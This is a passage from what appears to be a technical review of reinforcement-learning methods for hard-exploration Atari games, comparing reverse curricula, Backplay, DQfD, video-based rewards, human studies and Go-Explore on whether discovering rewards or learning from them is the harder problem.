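Experiments on simulated robots measure the effect of unordered starts more directly. Florensa, Held and colleagues (*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) trained a robot arm to put a ring on a peg, and to insert a key into a keyhole and turn it. The arm earned a reward only when it completed the task. The method used one example of the finished state and no demonstration.

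The curriculum grows outwards from that state. The program resets the arm to it and takes 50 random actions to produce a set of nearby starting states. After some training, it keeps the states from which the arm succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and takes random actions from those to find states further away. Each round uses 200 new starts, plus 100 from earlier rounds because the agent may forget old starts if it stops practising them.

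For comparison, Florensa and colleagues trained the same learner on starts spread over all feasible positions within 40 cm of the goal. The arm then succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and it was reliable only from positions very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it succeeded from many distant positions.

Some of the unordered starts were close to the goal. In the set of starting states used for testing, the ring was already on the peg in 14% and the key was somewhere in the keyhole in 22%. The arm still has to turn and push a key that is in the keyhole, but it has much less to discover than in the whole task. If the training starts were similar, the arm often began close to the goal and still learned little.

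A simpler maze task shows one way this can happen. With unordered starts, some agents learned to reach the goal from one side only. Florensa and colleagues explain that few attempts succeed early in training, and those few may all come from the same side. The agent then moves in the direction that worked from that side wherever it starts, so it has found the reward but learned the wrong general rule.

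They also tested a version that grew the set of starting states outwards from the goal but kept every state, however easy or hard. It learned more slowly than the full method but did better than the unordered starts. Growing outwards therefore helped by itself, and concentrating on starts of medium difficulty helped further.

This method would be hard to use on Montezuma's Revenge because it relies on random actions leading from the goal back to the ordinary starting states. A fall can kill Joe and opening a door uses up the key, so random play from late in the game would not lead back to the start. A recording solves this problem because it already contains the earlier states.

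### Backplay

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) developed almost the same method as OpenAI at about the same time, in *Backplay*. The main difference is that their starting points move back on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent's success rate. They also compared PPO with ordinary starts, unordered starts from the recording and ordered starts from the recording, which OpenAI did not publish.

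The first test used 100 mazes of 24 by 24 squares. At first the agent began fewer than four steps from the goal, and the distance roughly doubled every 350 rounds of training. From round 1,750 it always began at the ordinary start. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which the agent, after 2,000 rounds, reached the goal in at most five steps more than the shortest path. The reverse curriculum used the same mazes but no demonstrations.

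| Starting states | Mazes with shortest-path demonstrations | Demonstrations 5 steps longer | Demonstrations 10 steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unordered, from the demonstration | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| Reverse curriculum | 51 | 77 | 69 |
| Backplay | 100 | 94 | 99 |

Here, nearly all of the improvement came from starting the agent in states from a demonstration, as one would expect if finding the reward was the main obstacle. The order of those states added little to the final result, but it did affect speed and consistency. With shortest-path demonstrations, Backplay did well by about round 1,800, while unordered starts took until about round 3,000. The unordered scores are from the best run, whereas Resnick and colleagues describe Backplay's results as generally consistent.

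The order mattered far more in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up with bombs. A game can last 800 steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 otherwise. With only this reward, agents trained from ordinary or unordered starts learned nothing notable, while Backplay's agent learned to beat its opponents. After training on 100 maps, it won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new ones, with win rates from 18% to 85% depending on the map. Its opponents were copies of the program that had played the demonstration games. Four copies playing each other would each win about 20% of games, allowing for ties.

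Agents that began every game at the ordinary start learned to stop using bombs. A careless player often blows itself up, so avoiding bombs prevents some early losses, but a player needs bombs to beat competent opponents. Every game gave the agent a reward signal, either a win or a penalty, but it won too rarely to learn what bombs were good for.

Resnick and colleagues also analysed how the amount of training grows with distance in a simplified navigation task. Let M be the distance to the goal, α the probability that an action brings the agent one step closer, and m the number of steps by which the start moves back each time. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

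Backplay: (M² / m) × α^(−m)

Unordered starts: M³ / α

Ordinary start: at least M × α^(−M/2)

For M = 100 and α = 1/2, moving back one step at a time gives 20,000, unordered starts give 2 million, and the ordinary start gives about 10^17. Moving back ten steps at a time gives about 1 million, so a curriculum with large steps loses most of its advantage over unordered starts. The analysis assumes that all positions at the same distance from the goal are equally good, which is rarely true of a game. It still fits Resnick and colleagues' practical finding that training fails if the start moves back too fast, while moving it too slowly only wastes time.

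The experiments disagree on when to move the starting point. Resnick and colleagues first waited for a set success rate, which worked but took too long. They suggest that the agent needs enough experience of each part to judge how good its states are, but does not have to master it. OpenAI tried a fixed timetable and found that adjusting to the agent's progress was crucial on Montezuma's Revenge. A timetable is easier to set for a game of 800 steps than for one of 13,500 decisions with easy and hard passages. OpenAI's threshold of 20% also falls well short of mastery. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which applies a backward curriculum to 20 robot demonstrations, is much stricter, requiring nine successes in the last ten attempts from the current starting point.

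A demonstration can also slow learning. If it takes a poor route, a Backplay agent spends most of its early training on that route and may miss a shortcut that an agent trained from the ordinary start would find. Resnick and colleagues add that one recording is little help when every episode begins somewhere different. Montezuma's Revenge always begins in the same place, so it suits the method unusually well.

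### What the order contributes

Unordered resets put the agent near reward, so they isolate help with discovery better than a backward curriculum does. They were enough in the mazes, but not in Pommerman, for the robot arm or, by OpenAI's account, in Montezuma's Revenge. When unordered resets fail and ordered ones succeed, the agent must have needed more than a start near the reward.

One reply is that ordering the starts helps with discovery, and that unordered resets fail because they leave the agent too much to discover. In Pommerman the only reward comes at the end, and in an 800-step game a random start falls within the last 32 steps only 4% of the time. From most unordered starts, the agent would face a long stretch of unfamiliar play and have little chance of winning. With a backward curriculum, it has only a short unfamiliar stretch before it reaches a part of the game it can already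 play.

That reply works less well for Montezuma's Revenge, which gives rewards all along the route. If the only reward came after 13,500 choices, ordered starts would need about 2,000 times less training than unordered ones, by the cliff-walk arithmetic. With frequent rewards, the unfamiliar stretches are much shorter, so the difference should be much smaller. The remaining benefit of ordered starts probably comes from easier credit assignment. With unordered starts, a good move is often followed by bad play and a low score. The network also has to learn every room at once, when it can't yet play any of them well.

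The starting states need not follow one order through the whole game. Mhammedi and Cohan trained their agent on all ten segments of each demonstration at the same time, and it still averaged far more on Montezuma's Revenge than OpenAI's agent scored in its recorded game. This suggests that order matters mainly within the stretch leading up to a reward, where credit has to pass back from each decision to the one before. However, they used several demonstrations, which makes the two results harder to compare.

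So we can't attribute all of OpenAI's success to letting the agent skip the search for rewards. A count of the rewards the agent collected from unordered starting states would have shown how much the order also helped it learn.

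## Guiding the agent with recorded play or video, without resets

An agent that begins every episode at the start of the game has to play the whole route itself, so if recorded play raises its score, the gain can't come from shorter episodes, as it might with resets. Researchers have given such agents either logged games, which include every action and reward, or ordinary videos. In a related experiment, cognitive scientists gave people a video or an instruction manual before their first game.

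### Recorded steps in the agent's memory

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a version of DQN that trains on recorded human play as well as its own play. For Montezuma's Revenge, one person played five games and scored between 32,300 and 34,900 in each. The recordings contain 17,949 steps, each with the screen, the action and the reward.

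DQfD first makes 750,000 updates on these recordings alone, before it plays at all. Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses, or measures of error:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

- J_DQ is the usual one-step Q-learning error.
- J_n is the error against a ten-step target, which adds up the next ten rewards before it relies on an estimate.
- J_E is the imitation loss, which pushes the network towards the player's actions.
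- J_L2 penalises large network weights, so that the network is less likely to memorise a small set of recordings.

The ten-step target helps with credit assignment because the first key's value can pass back along the 70-decision path in as few as seven updates instead of 70.

If the player chose action p in a recorded state s, the imitation loss there is

J_E(Q) = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, p)

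The maximum runs over all actions a, and the margin m(a) is 0 for the player's action and 0.8 for any other. If the network assigns a value of 2.0 to the player's action and 1.5 to the best alternative, adding the margin to the alternative gives 2.3, so the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when every alternative's value is at least 0.8 below that of the player's action.

Without this loss, training on the recordings alone produces inaccurate value estimates. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate among all actions available in the next state, but the player tried only one of them. The network's estimates for the others are arbitrary, and Q-learning would spread the highest of them to earlier states on the player's route.

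After this first phase, the agent plays from the ordinary start and adds its own steps to the same memory. When the memory is full, it overwrites its own old steps but never the recorded ones. The agent trains more often on steps whose values it predicted badly, and recorded steps get extra priority, so the share of recorded steps in training isn't fixed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent used the recordings more and more as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the recordings became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

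### Scores with and without the recordings

Hester and colleagues ran two controls. One was a similar Q-learning agent with no recordings, and so no first phase or imitation loss. The other was behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the player's actions without using reward. The table gives averages over four runs, taken from each agent's best stretch of 3 million steps.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
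|---|---|---|---|
| The player's recorded games | 32,300 to 34,900 | 3,662 to 47,821 | 70,375 to 74,456 |
| Q-learning without recordings | 0.1 | 0 | 154 |
| Behaviour cloning | 576 | 183 | 43,048 |
| DQfD | 4,638 | 57 | 42,457 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored almost nothing without recordings and about as much as an average human player with them. Across the 42 games Hester and colleagues tried, the recordings gave DQfD a head start in almost all of them, and it did better than the agent without recordings in 41 during the first million steps. But DQfD's best stretch scored higher than the other agent's in only 20 games, and lower in 22.

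This pattern favours OpenAI's view that discovery was the main difficulty. In many games, an agent without recordings could catch up by playing longer. In Montezuma's Revenge it could not, presumably because more practice does little for an agent that hardly ever finds a reward.

The result for Private Eye is harder to interpret. OpenAI named it as another game where exploration was the harder problem, and the agent without recordings failed there. But behaviour cloning, which learns nothing from reward, scored as well as DQfD. Copying the player's actions was enough to produce the whole gain, so we can't infer from DQfD's score whether learning from reward is easy once the agent has found it.

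Copying worked much less well in Montezuma's Revenge, where behaviour cloning earned less than 2% of the player's score. Hester and colleagues note that in most games the network couldn't reproduce all of the player's choices even on the recorded screens. Small errors add up over a long route. A network that made a wrong choice in 1% of decisions would get through 70 decisions without a mistake about half the time, and one that did so in 5% would manage it about 3% of the time. Not every wrong choice is fatal, but a mistake can take the agent to situations the recordings don't cover.

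DQfD could correct such mistakes through its own play, yet it reached only about a seventh of the player's lowest score. Its memory held every reward the player had collected throughout training, so the agent did not have to find those rewards before learning from them. Something else must have limited its score. It may have had trouble passing credit back over long stretches, or the recordings may not have covered the situations its own choices led to.

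The way recorded play was used also mattered, because an agent can have the rewards in its training data and still learn little from them. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, which introduced unordered resets to states from human play, also proposed mixing recorded steps into the agent's training data. Hester and colleagues describe the results of mixing as only slightly better than random play and worse than those from resets. When they tried mixing with their own recordings and ten-step targets, but without an imitation loss, it did worse than DQfD, particularly on Montezuma's Revenge.

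### A better learner with the same recordings

A year later, a second group at DeepMind used the same five games to train a much higher-scoring agent. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) combined DQfD with Ape-X DQN, a system in which many copies of the game supply experience to one learner. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, averaged 29,384 on Montezuma's Revenge, more than six times DQfD's score. It also reached 3,997 on Pitfall and 100,747 on Private Eye, where it beat the player's best game by a wide margin.

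The recordings were no more informative than before, so the improvement must have come from how the agent learned or how much it played. Pohlen and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game at once, which probably gave their agent much more experience than DQfD had. They also dropped the initial training on recordings alone and trained on a fixed mixture of 25% recorded steps and 75% the agent's own steps. They applied the imitation loss only to the player's best game.

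Three other changes affected how the agent handled distant and large rewards. The first was raising the discount factor from DQfD's 0.99 to 0.999. Pohlen and colleagues note that rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart. A reward 300 decisions away counts for 74% of its value with the higher factor, compared with only 5% with the lower one.

Such a high factor tends to make Q-learning unstable. Consecutive screens look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one screen often raises the estimate for the next. The next screen's estimate is part of the target for the first, so errors can compound. Pohlen and colleagues added a "temporal consistency" loss, which penalises updates that change the next screen's estimate.

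They also compressed the value estimates with the function

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This turns a value of 100 into about 10 and a value of 10,000 into about 199. The agent can then learn from the game's actual points without very large values disrupting training. Many earlier agents had capped every reward at 1, which makes a small reward count as much as a large one.

Pohlen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the results on six games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye:

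- Without recordings, scores fell severely in the games with sparse rewards. In games where random actions find rewards easily, the recordings could even do harm.
- Without the temporal consistency loss, the agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed.
- Without the compressed values, training remained stable but scores were significantly worse.
- Without the imitation loss, little changed.

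The last result is the most useful for judging OpenAI's claim. Without the imitation loss, the agent uses the recordings as extra experience and is not trained to copy the player. It always starts from the beginning of the game and receives the ordinary reward. This is close to the clean test described earlier, although the recordings still contain correct actions. The agent succeeded with the recordings and did badly without them, which is good evidence that finding the reward was a major obstacle.

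But success also depended on the learner. The version without the consistency loss had the same recordings and still collapsed. Together with DQfD's low score, this suggests that agents of this kind also had serious trouble learning from known rewards, and that researchers had to solve this problem before recordings could take an agent through the first level.

It is less clear why DQfD needed an imitation loss and Ape-X DQfD did not. Pohlen and colleagues think the loss had little effect because they applied it to only one recorded game. Another possible reason is that their agent played from the start of training, so it could try the actions the player had avoided and correct its arbitrary estimates of their value.

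### Recordings that never match the current episode

Montezuma's Revenge always begins the same way, so a recorded route remains correct in every episode. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) removes this advantage by introducing eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where the starting position and the layout or appearance of objects change in every episode. The agent sees only what is in front of it. In the task called Baseball, it has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and collect an apple in the next room. In most of the tasks, an apple is the only positive reward.

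Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. The agent, R2D3, resembles Ape-X DQfD but has a network with memory, and it learns from recorded steps without an imitation loss. Gulcehre and colleagues compared it with three others:

- R2D2 was the same agent without demonstrations.
- A version labelled DQfD had demonstrations but no memory.
- Behaviour cloning used R2D3's type of network to copy the demonstrators.

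R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat human performance on four. None of the other agents learned any. R2D2 never received a positive reward in at least 10 billion steps of training on each task. Finding reward was clearly an obstacle, but R2D3's failure on two tasks shows that demonstrations alone did not remove every difficulty. An agent that sees only part of the world also needs memory to know what it has already done.

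On four of the six tasks that R2D3 learned, it worked best when each training example had only a 1 in 256 chance of coming from a demonstration, or about one demonstration excerpt every eight updates of 32 examples. The ratio made little difference on the other two tasks. Song and colleagues' theory requires a significant share of recorded data in every update, so it is surprising that so little was enough. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that too many demonstrations may lead the agent to fit the recorded episodes at the expense of new ones.

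After 500 million steps of training in Baseball, none of the agents, with or without demonstrations, earned a reward in 200 test episodes. But the R2D3 agents, which had demonstrations, were already picking up and raising the bat, while R2D2, which had none, rarely touched it. By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents earned the reward in almost every episode. The other two had trouble hitting the ball off its stand.

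The agent still had to search for reward in its own episodes, but the demonstrations made the search much shorter by directing the agent towards useful objects. Gulcehre and colleagues call this guided exploration. It differs somewhat from resets, which OpenAI describes as a means of bypassing exploration.

In a task called Push Blocks, the agent still had a lot to learn after that. It has to push a block into a hole in the floor, and the block's colour must match a sensor there. Pushing in the wrong block makes the episode impossible to win. After 5 billion steps, R2D2 was still wandering around the room more or less at random, while R2D3 spent its time in the relevant area and pushed blocks much more often. By 12 billion steps, R2D3 was getting blocks into the hole fairly often but had not yet learned to match the colour. It began to learn quickly from reward only after about 20 billion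 steps.

An agent that chooses blocks at random will sometimes choose the right one, so R2D3 probably opened the door by chance well before it learned the rule. If so, much of the delay came from learning why some attempts succeeded and others failed, which is closer to credit assignment and skill acquisition than to discovery.

R2D3's two failures had different causes, though Gulcehre and colleagues first suspected that both tasks demanded too much memory. In Throw Across, only 54% of the demonstrations had been successful, and when they added 30 more, every run solved the task. In Remember Sensor, the agent has to remember a colour while it walks down a long hallway and back. Changes that shortened the episodes and preserved more of the agent's memory led to occasional success. When an agent fails with demonstrations, as in Throw Across, the reason may be only that there were too few good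 ones.

### A reward for each second of video

All of these agents had access to the player's actions and rewards. Aytar and colleagues used YouTube videos, which include neither. The videos also differ from the agent's screen in size, colour and resolution, and some have text or a picture of the player on top. To follow such a video, an agent must recognise when two different-looking pictures show the same moment in the game.

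A network learned to convert a short run of frames into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that should be similar for similar situations. It trained on three unlabelled videos of each game by doing two tasks. In the first, it received two frames from one video and estimated how far apart they were, choosing among six ranges from zero to 200 frames. To do this well, it has to recognise how the game changes over time. In the second, it matched frames with the sound at that point in the video. Games often play a sound when the player jumps or picks something up, so this task encourages the network to pick out important events.

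To check the embedding, Aytar and colleagues picked a frame in one video, found its closest match in a second video, and then found that frame's closest match in the first. With a good embedding, the final frame is within one frame of the original. This happened for 44.2% of frames, compared with 30.5% when they matched raw pixels.

They then took a single video and set a checkpoint every 16 frames, which is about one per second at their rate of 9,000 frames for ten minutes. The agent earns a reward of 0.5 when the similarity between its current embedding and that of a checkpoint exceeds 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Only the next two checkpoints count at any time, so the agent can skip one but has to follow the video roughly in order. It also receives two extra inputs that measure how close it is to each of those two checkpoints.

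Aytar and colleagues trained the agent with IMPALA, a system that runs many copies of a game in parallel. One version of the agent received only the checkpoint rewards, while another also received the game's own rewards. The table shows averages over 200 games for the best agent of each kind, with Ape-X DQfD for comparison.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,743.0 | 6,464.0 | 69,571.0 |
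| Ape-X DQfD | 29,384.0 | 3,996.7 | 100,747.4 |
| Video, without game reward | 37,232.7 | 54,912.4 | 98,212.5 |
| Video, with game reward | 58,175.1 | 76,812.5 | 98,763.2 |

Without a video, the same learner scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge and collected only the first two rewards in Private Eye. (For the version with both rewards, OpenAI lists a score of 41,098 on Montezuma's Revenge beside its own 74,500, presumably from an earlier draft of the video paper.)

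Aytar and colleagues trained an agent on each of three videos of Montezuma's Revenge, and all three agents cleared the first level. The agent whose video looked least like its own screen scored highest, so differences in appearance did not hurt performance much.

The method of matching frames mattered much more. When Aytar and colleagues matched frames by raw pixels instead of embeddings, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in the other two games. The video showed the same route to the rewards in both cases, but with raw pixels the agent lacked a reliable signal that it was on that route.

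### What the substitute reward makes easier

An agent scored 37,232.7 without seeing the game's reward, but this does not show that it completely overcame the problem of discovery, because the experiment replaced that problem. The agent was already earning other rewards on its way to the key, so it did not have to find the key and then learn from the 100 points it earns there.

This dense substitute reward helps with credit assignment as much as with discovery. At the pace of the person in the video, the agent would pass about four checkpoints on the way to the first key, or one every 16 decisions. If the agent misses a jump, the rewards soon stop, and only a few recent decisions could be the cause. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 16 decisions away keeps 85% of its value, compared with 5% for a reward 300 decisions away.

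Aytar and colleagues acknowledge that even if an agent finds a reward by chance, learning is unstable when the signal has to pass back over a very long stretch of play. Their method removes most of those long stretches, so we can't tell from its success whether finding the reward or learning from it had been the bigger problem.

The video agent and Ape-X DQfD scored about the same in Private Eye, but in Pitfall the video agent scored almost 14 times as much without game reward. Rewards in Pitfall are very sparse, and the game also has many penalties. Ape-X DQfD averaged only about 4,000 points there, even though its recordings included the rewards and the best recorded game scored 47,821. The frequent checkpoints may have helped the video agent over stretches where Ape-X DQfD struggled to assign credit. But the learners, the recordings and probably the amount of play also differed, so the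 comparison only suggests this explanation.

Varying the spacing of the checkpoints would be a better test. With one checkpoint at each key and door, the agent would still know the route but would have to pass credit back over much longer stretches. Fast learning would still support OpenAI's view, but if the agent learned only with checkpoints one second apart, credit assignment would look like the larger problem.

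The extra input also helps the agent, because its two numbers indicate whether the agent is getting closer to the next checkpoint on the route. In a variant of the experiment, Aytar and colleagues gave the agent the embedding of the next checkpoint, and it learned significantly faster. The two numbers are part of the network's input, so the agent presumably had them during the final tests as well as in training. The final scores would then come from an agent that was still following a video, whereas DQfD and OpenAI's agent received only the game as input when they were tested.

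The experiment does show that an ordinary learner, given feedback about once a second, can learn the movements themselves, and with them most of the skill the game requires. The agent had no record of the player's button presses, so it had to work out for itself how to climb, jump and avoid enemies. Aytar and colleagues observe that it improved the timing of its jumps while keeping to the route in the video.

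### People who watch or read first

An artificial agent has to learn to see the screen and control the character while it learns where to go. People already have most of the first two abilities before they start playing, so a demonstration mainly gives them information about the game. This makes people in some ways better subjects than agents for testing OpenAI's argument.

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, tested this with Frostbite, a game of ice floes, igloos, birds and fish. None of the participants had played it before. One group started playing straight away. A second first read the original instruction manual, and a third watched a video of one 86-second game. The player in the video was another participant, not an expert, whose game ranked above 79% of those in an earlier round. A fourth group played with the objects blurred, so that a bird or a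 fish appeared as a coloured patch.

| Group | People | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 |
| Watched a video | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Watching less than a minute and a half of play tripled the average score. Players without preparation needed about five minutes to play as well as the video and manual groups did in their first game. The manual group did best, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that reading is better than watching.

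The manual helped people too, even though it has no moves to copy, which suggests that they weren't simply copying what they saw in the video. Tsividis and colleagues take the manual's success as a hint that people use either kind of information to build a model of how the game works, and then plan with it. Behaviour cloning neither builds such a model nor plans, which may be part of why five full games helped it so little in Montezuma's Revenge.

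Blurring the objects made no significant difference, so knowing what a bird or a fish is seems to matter little in Frostbite. But more general knowledge matters a great deal. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports that people took about two minutes to solve a game, but over 20 when it was changed so that some of their prior knowledge no longer applied. Knowing that objects are important, and that things that look alike behave alike, was critical. Players could still use both of these ideas in the blurred version of Frostbite.

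These results suggest why a demonstration helps a person so much more than it helps an agent. Someone who sees Panama Joe climb down a ladder, jump over the skull and take the key learns that ladders are safe, skulls are dangerous and keys are worth having, and can apply all of this in the next room. DQfD starts with 17,949 recorded steps and no concept of an object, so it has to learn from those steps both what a ladder looks like and what to do with one.

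Frostbite, however, is not a hard-exploration game. People with no preparation scored points in their first game, so they did not need a video to find a reward, although a video may have shown them larger rewards. A more relevant test would be to show some players the route through Montezuma's Revenge and leave others to find it themselves. If the players who had seen the route did much better from the start, discovery would be the main difficulty, at least for people.

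There is some reason to expect it would not be the only one. OpenAI's researchers were novices at the game and could reach the score in their demonstration only by rewinding to correct mistakes. They knew what to do next but could not do it reliably for 15 minutes.

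## Letting the agent find its own demonstrations and counting the cost

After its first phase, Go-Explore is in much the same position as those researchers, because it has a route through the game but can't play it reliably. The method, from Uber's AI laboratory, first searches a game for its own demonstrations and then trains a network on them. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) counted the frames each phase took on Montezuma's Revenge, which measures discovery and skill acquisition separately.

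### Search first, training afterwards

The search phase uses no neural network. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, grouped into cells. In the version without game knowledge, a cell contains all the screens that look the same after the program shrinks them to 11 by 8 grey pixels in eight shades. For each cell, the archive stores a saved game state, the actions that led there from the opening, and the score. The search repeats four steps:

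1. It picks a cell at random, with a preference for cells it has rarely picked or seen.
2. It restores that cell's saved game state.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions. At each decision it repeats the previous action 95% of the time, so Joe tends to keep moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route.

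The blind cliff walk shows why this takes so few steps. A searcher that always returned to the furthest state it had reached would need two tries on average for each new choice. If it could restore that state directly, each try would be a single step, so 20 choices would take 40 steps. Random play would take about two million. If the searcher had to repeat the known choices before every try, it would take 420 steps. The real search is less efficient because it doesn't know which cells lead to progress.

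The search produces a list of button presses that works only if the game unfolds exactly as before. The second phase, robustification, trains a network on such lists with OpenAI's backward curriculum. Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions and a random delay at the start of the game, so the network has to handle situations that did not arise during the search.

### The frame counts

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search with and without game knowledge. With game knowledge, each cell records Joe's position, room and level, and where he found the keys he is carrying.

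| | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve level 1 | Solve level 3 |
| Searches that succeeded | 57 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| Average frames until a successful search reached the goal | 640 million | 173 million |
| Average frames of robustification | 4.35 billion | 4.59 billion |
| Successful robustification runs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

"Go-Explore" describes it as surprising that robustification takes more frames than search. It took nearly seven times as many frames as finding a solution to level 1, and about 27 times as many as finding one to level 3. At face value, this contradicts OpenAI's conclusion that discovery is the harder part.

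Game knowledge mainly sped up the search, reducing the frames needed to solve level 1 from 640 million to 58 million. It also guided which cells the program picked. The program strongly favoured cells at locations it had not yet visited with more keys, and it was ten times less likely to pick a cell for each level that cell was behind the furthest one reached. The network received only the screen, so it got none of this information directly.

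Robustification took about as many frames on average in both versions, although one set of demonstrations covered three levels and the other usually covered one. Skills from the first level may carry over to later ones. But the frame counts only run until training produced the network that later tested best, and Ecoffet and colleagues stopped the runs without game knowledge at 5 billion frames, while those with game knowledge could continue to 10 billion. The similar averages may partly reflect these different limits.

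The networks trained without game knowledge averaged 43,763 points and solved level 1 in 99.8% of tests. The searches had averaged 57,439 points, but in 51 of the 57 successful searches, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that keeps producing 1,000-point gems in the last room. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded those routes before training, so the lower average doesn't mean that the networks failed to learn.

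### The price of ten demonstrations

Counting all the searches behind each trained network changes the comparison. Each robustification run used ten demonstrations, each from a different successful search. At a success rate of 57%, ten successes take about 17.5 searches. Each search ran for 1.2 billion frames, so the ten demonstrations required about 21 billion frames, nearly five times as many as robustification.

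If each search had stopped when it solved level 1, the searches would have used about 15 billion frames, with 6.4 billion going to the ten that succeeded and about 9 billion to those that failed. With game knowledge, ten searches that stopped on solving level 3 would use only about 1.7 billion frames, well below the 4.59 billion used for robustification. But according to the appendix on performance, those searches actually ran for 600 million frames each, so the ten demonstrations took 6 billion frames, more than robustification did.

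| Demonstrations | No game knowledge, full searches | No game knowledge, stopping on success | Game knowledge, full searches | Game knowledge, stopping at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.17 billion |
| 4 | 8.4 billion | 6.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21 billion | 15 billion | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |

The method may need fewer than ten demonstrations. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), the first announcement of the method, used four demonstrations without game knowledge and reported that every attempt at robustification worked. That training was an easier test because it included the random delay at the start but no sticky actions.

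One demonstration was often too few. Only 40% of attempts to robustify a single solution to level 1 succeeded, while all five runs with ten demonstrations succeeded. If the true success rate with ten had also been 40%, all five runs would have succeeded only about 1% of the time.

Part of the improvement may come from having more chances. A run with ten demonstrations succeeds once the agent can match any one of them from the start of the game. If each had an independent 40% chance, at least one would work in 99.4% of runs. But the ten demonstrations shared one training budget, so each got only about a tenth of the practice. What the agent learned from one route probably also helped it with others.

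If Ecoffet and colleagues had instead used one demonstration at a time and tried again after each failure, they would have needed 2.5 attempts on average. At 4.35 billion frames per attempt, robustification would have taken about 11 billion frames, and the searches would have taken about 4 billion if they stopped on success. The total of 15 billion is lower than the 20 billion used for ten demonstrations on the same terms, but robustification would account for nearly three quarters of it instead of about a fifth. Which phase uses more frames therefore depends partly on whether researchers make training reliable by finding more demonstrations or by repeating failed runs.

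A frame of robustification also takes more computing than a frame of search, because the network must choose actions and learn from them. One machine with 22 processor cores processed about 45 million frames of search per hour, while 16 graphics processors together processed about 75 million frames of robustification per hour. Producing ten demonstrations from full searches without game knowledge took about 470 hours on one 22-core machine, and each robustification run took about 920 hours of graphics-processor time. The hardware is too different for an exact comparison, but the search looks much smaller relative to robustification when measured in computing time instead of frames.

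### The saving from restored states

All these counts leave out the play that the search avoided by restoring saved states instead of replaying the stored actions from the start of the game each time. Lehman and colleagues report that restoring states let the search solve level 1 of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than replaying would have.

The later appendix estimates how many frames the search would need if replaying were counted. Without game knowledge, a successful search would need about 33 billion frames to solve level 1. With it, reaching the end of level 3 would take about 12 billion. Ten demonstrations would then take more than 330 billion frames without game knowledge, even before counting failed searches, and about 120 billion with it. Comparing these totals with the frame count for robustification exaggerates how many more frames discovery needs than skill acquisition, because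 robustification also starts from saved states and its count doesn't include any replaying.

The search would use nearly all the extra frames to return to places it had already found. An ordinary agent also has to return to such places, but it can't replay a stored list of actions, so it needs enough skill to repeat the route. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that earlier novelty-seeking agents failed at this in two ways. In "detachment", the agent leaves a promising area and forgets how to get back, and the area no longer offers a novelty bonus to attract it. In "derailment", the agent's random exploratory actions stop it from reaching the place where it would explore further. If 1% of its actions are random and every random action is fatal, it will complete a route of 1,000 decisions about once in 23,000 attempts.

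Discovery and skill are less clearly separate than OpenAI's argument implies, because an unaided agent may fail to find a later reward if it can't reliably repeat the earlier part of the route. Go-Explore's search doesn't need that skill, so its frame count shows how few frames discovery can take when the agent can return to any known place without having to play its way back.

### Routes through Pitfall that the network could not learn

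Without game knowledge, the search reached 22 rooms of Pitfall and found no reward. Many rooms in the game look nearly identical, and Ecoffet and colleagues think that shrinking the screens put too many different places in the same cell. They had also chosen the settings by trying many combinations on Montezuma's Revenge, and the frame counts above don't include the frames used in those trials.

When cells recorded the character's position and the room number in Pitfall, the search visited all 255 rooms, and its best routes averaged 70,264 points. The lowest final score among its 40 runs was 47,534 points, which the runs took an average of 794 million frames to reach. But the network failed to learn the full-length routes. Ecoffet and colleagues tried five times, using one demonstration each time, and the starting point never moved back close to the beginning of the demonstration.

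They then cut the routes roughly in half, to an average of 8,304 decisions and 35,824 points. Each of the ten robustification runs used four of these shorter demonstrations. The runs took 8.2 billion frames on average and produced networks that averaged 59,494 points. That is more than any of the demonstrations scored, so the networks must have collected some rewards that were not on the recorded routes.

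The successful runs used shorter demonstrations, but they also used four of them, so the failures don't show that the long routes were too hard to learn. Even at the 40% success rate of single demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge, five runs in a row would fail about 8% of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that several long demonstrations might have worked and say they had no time to try.

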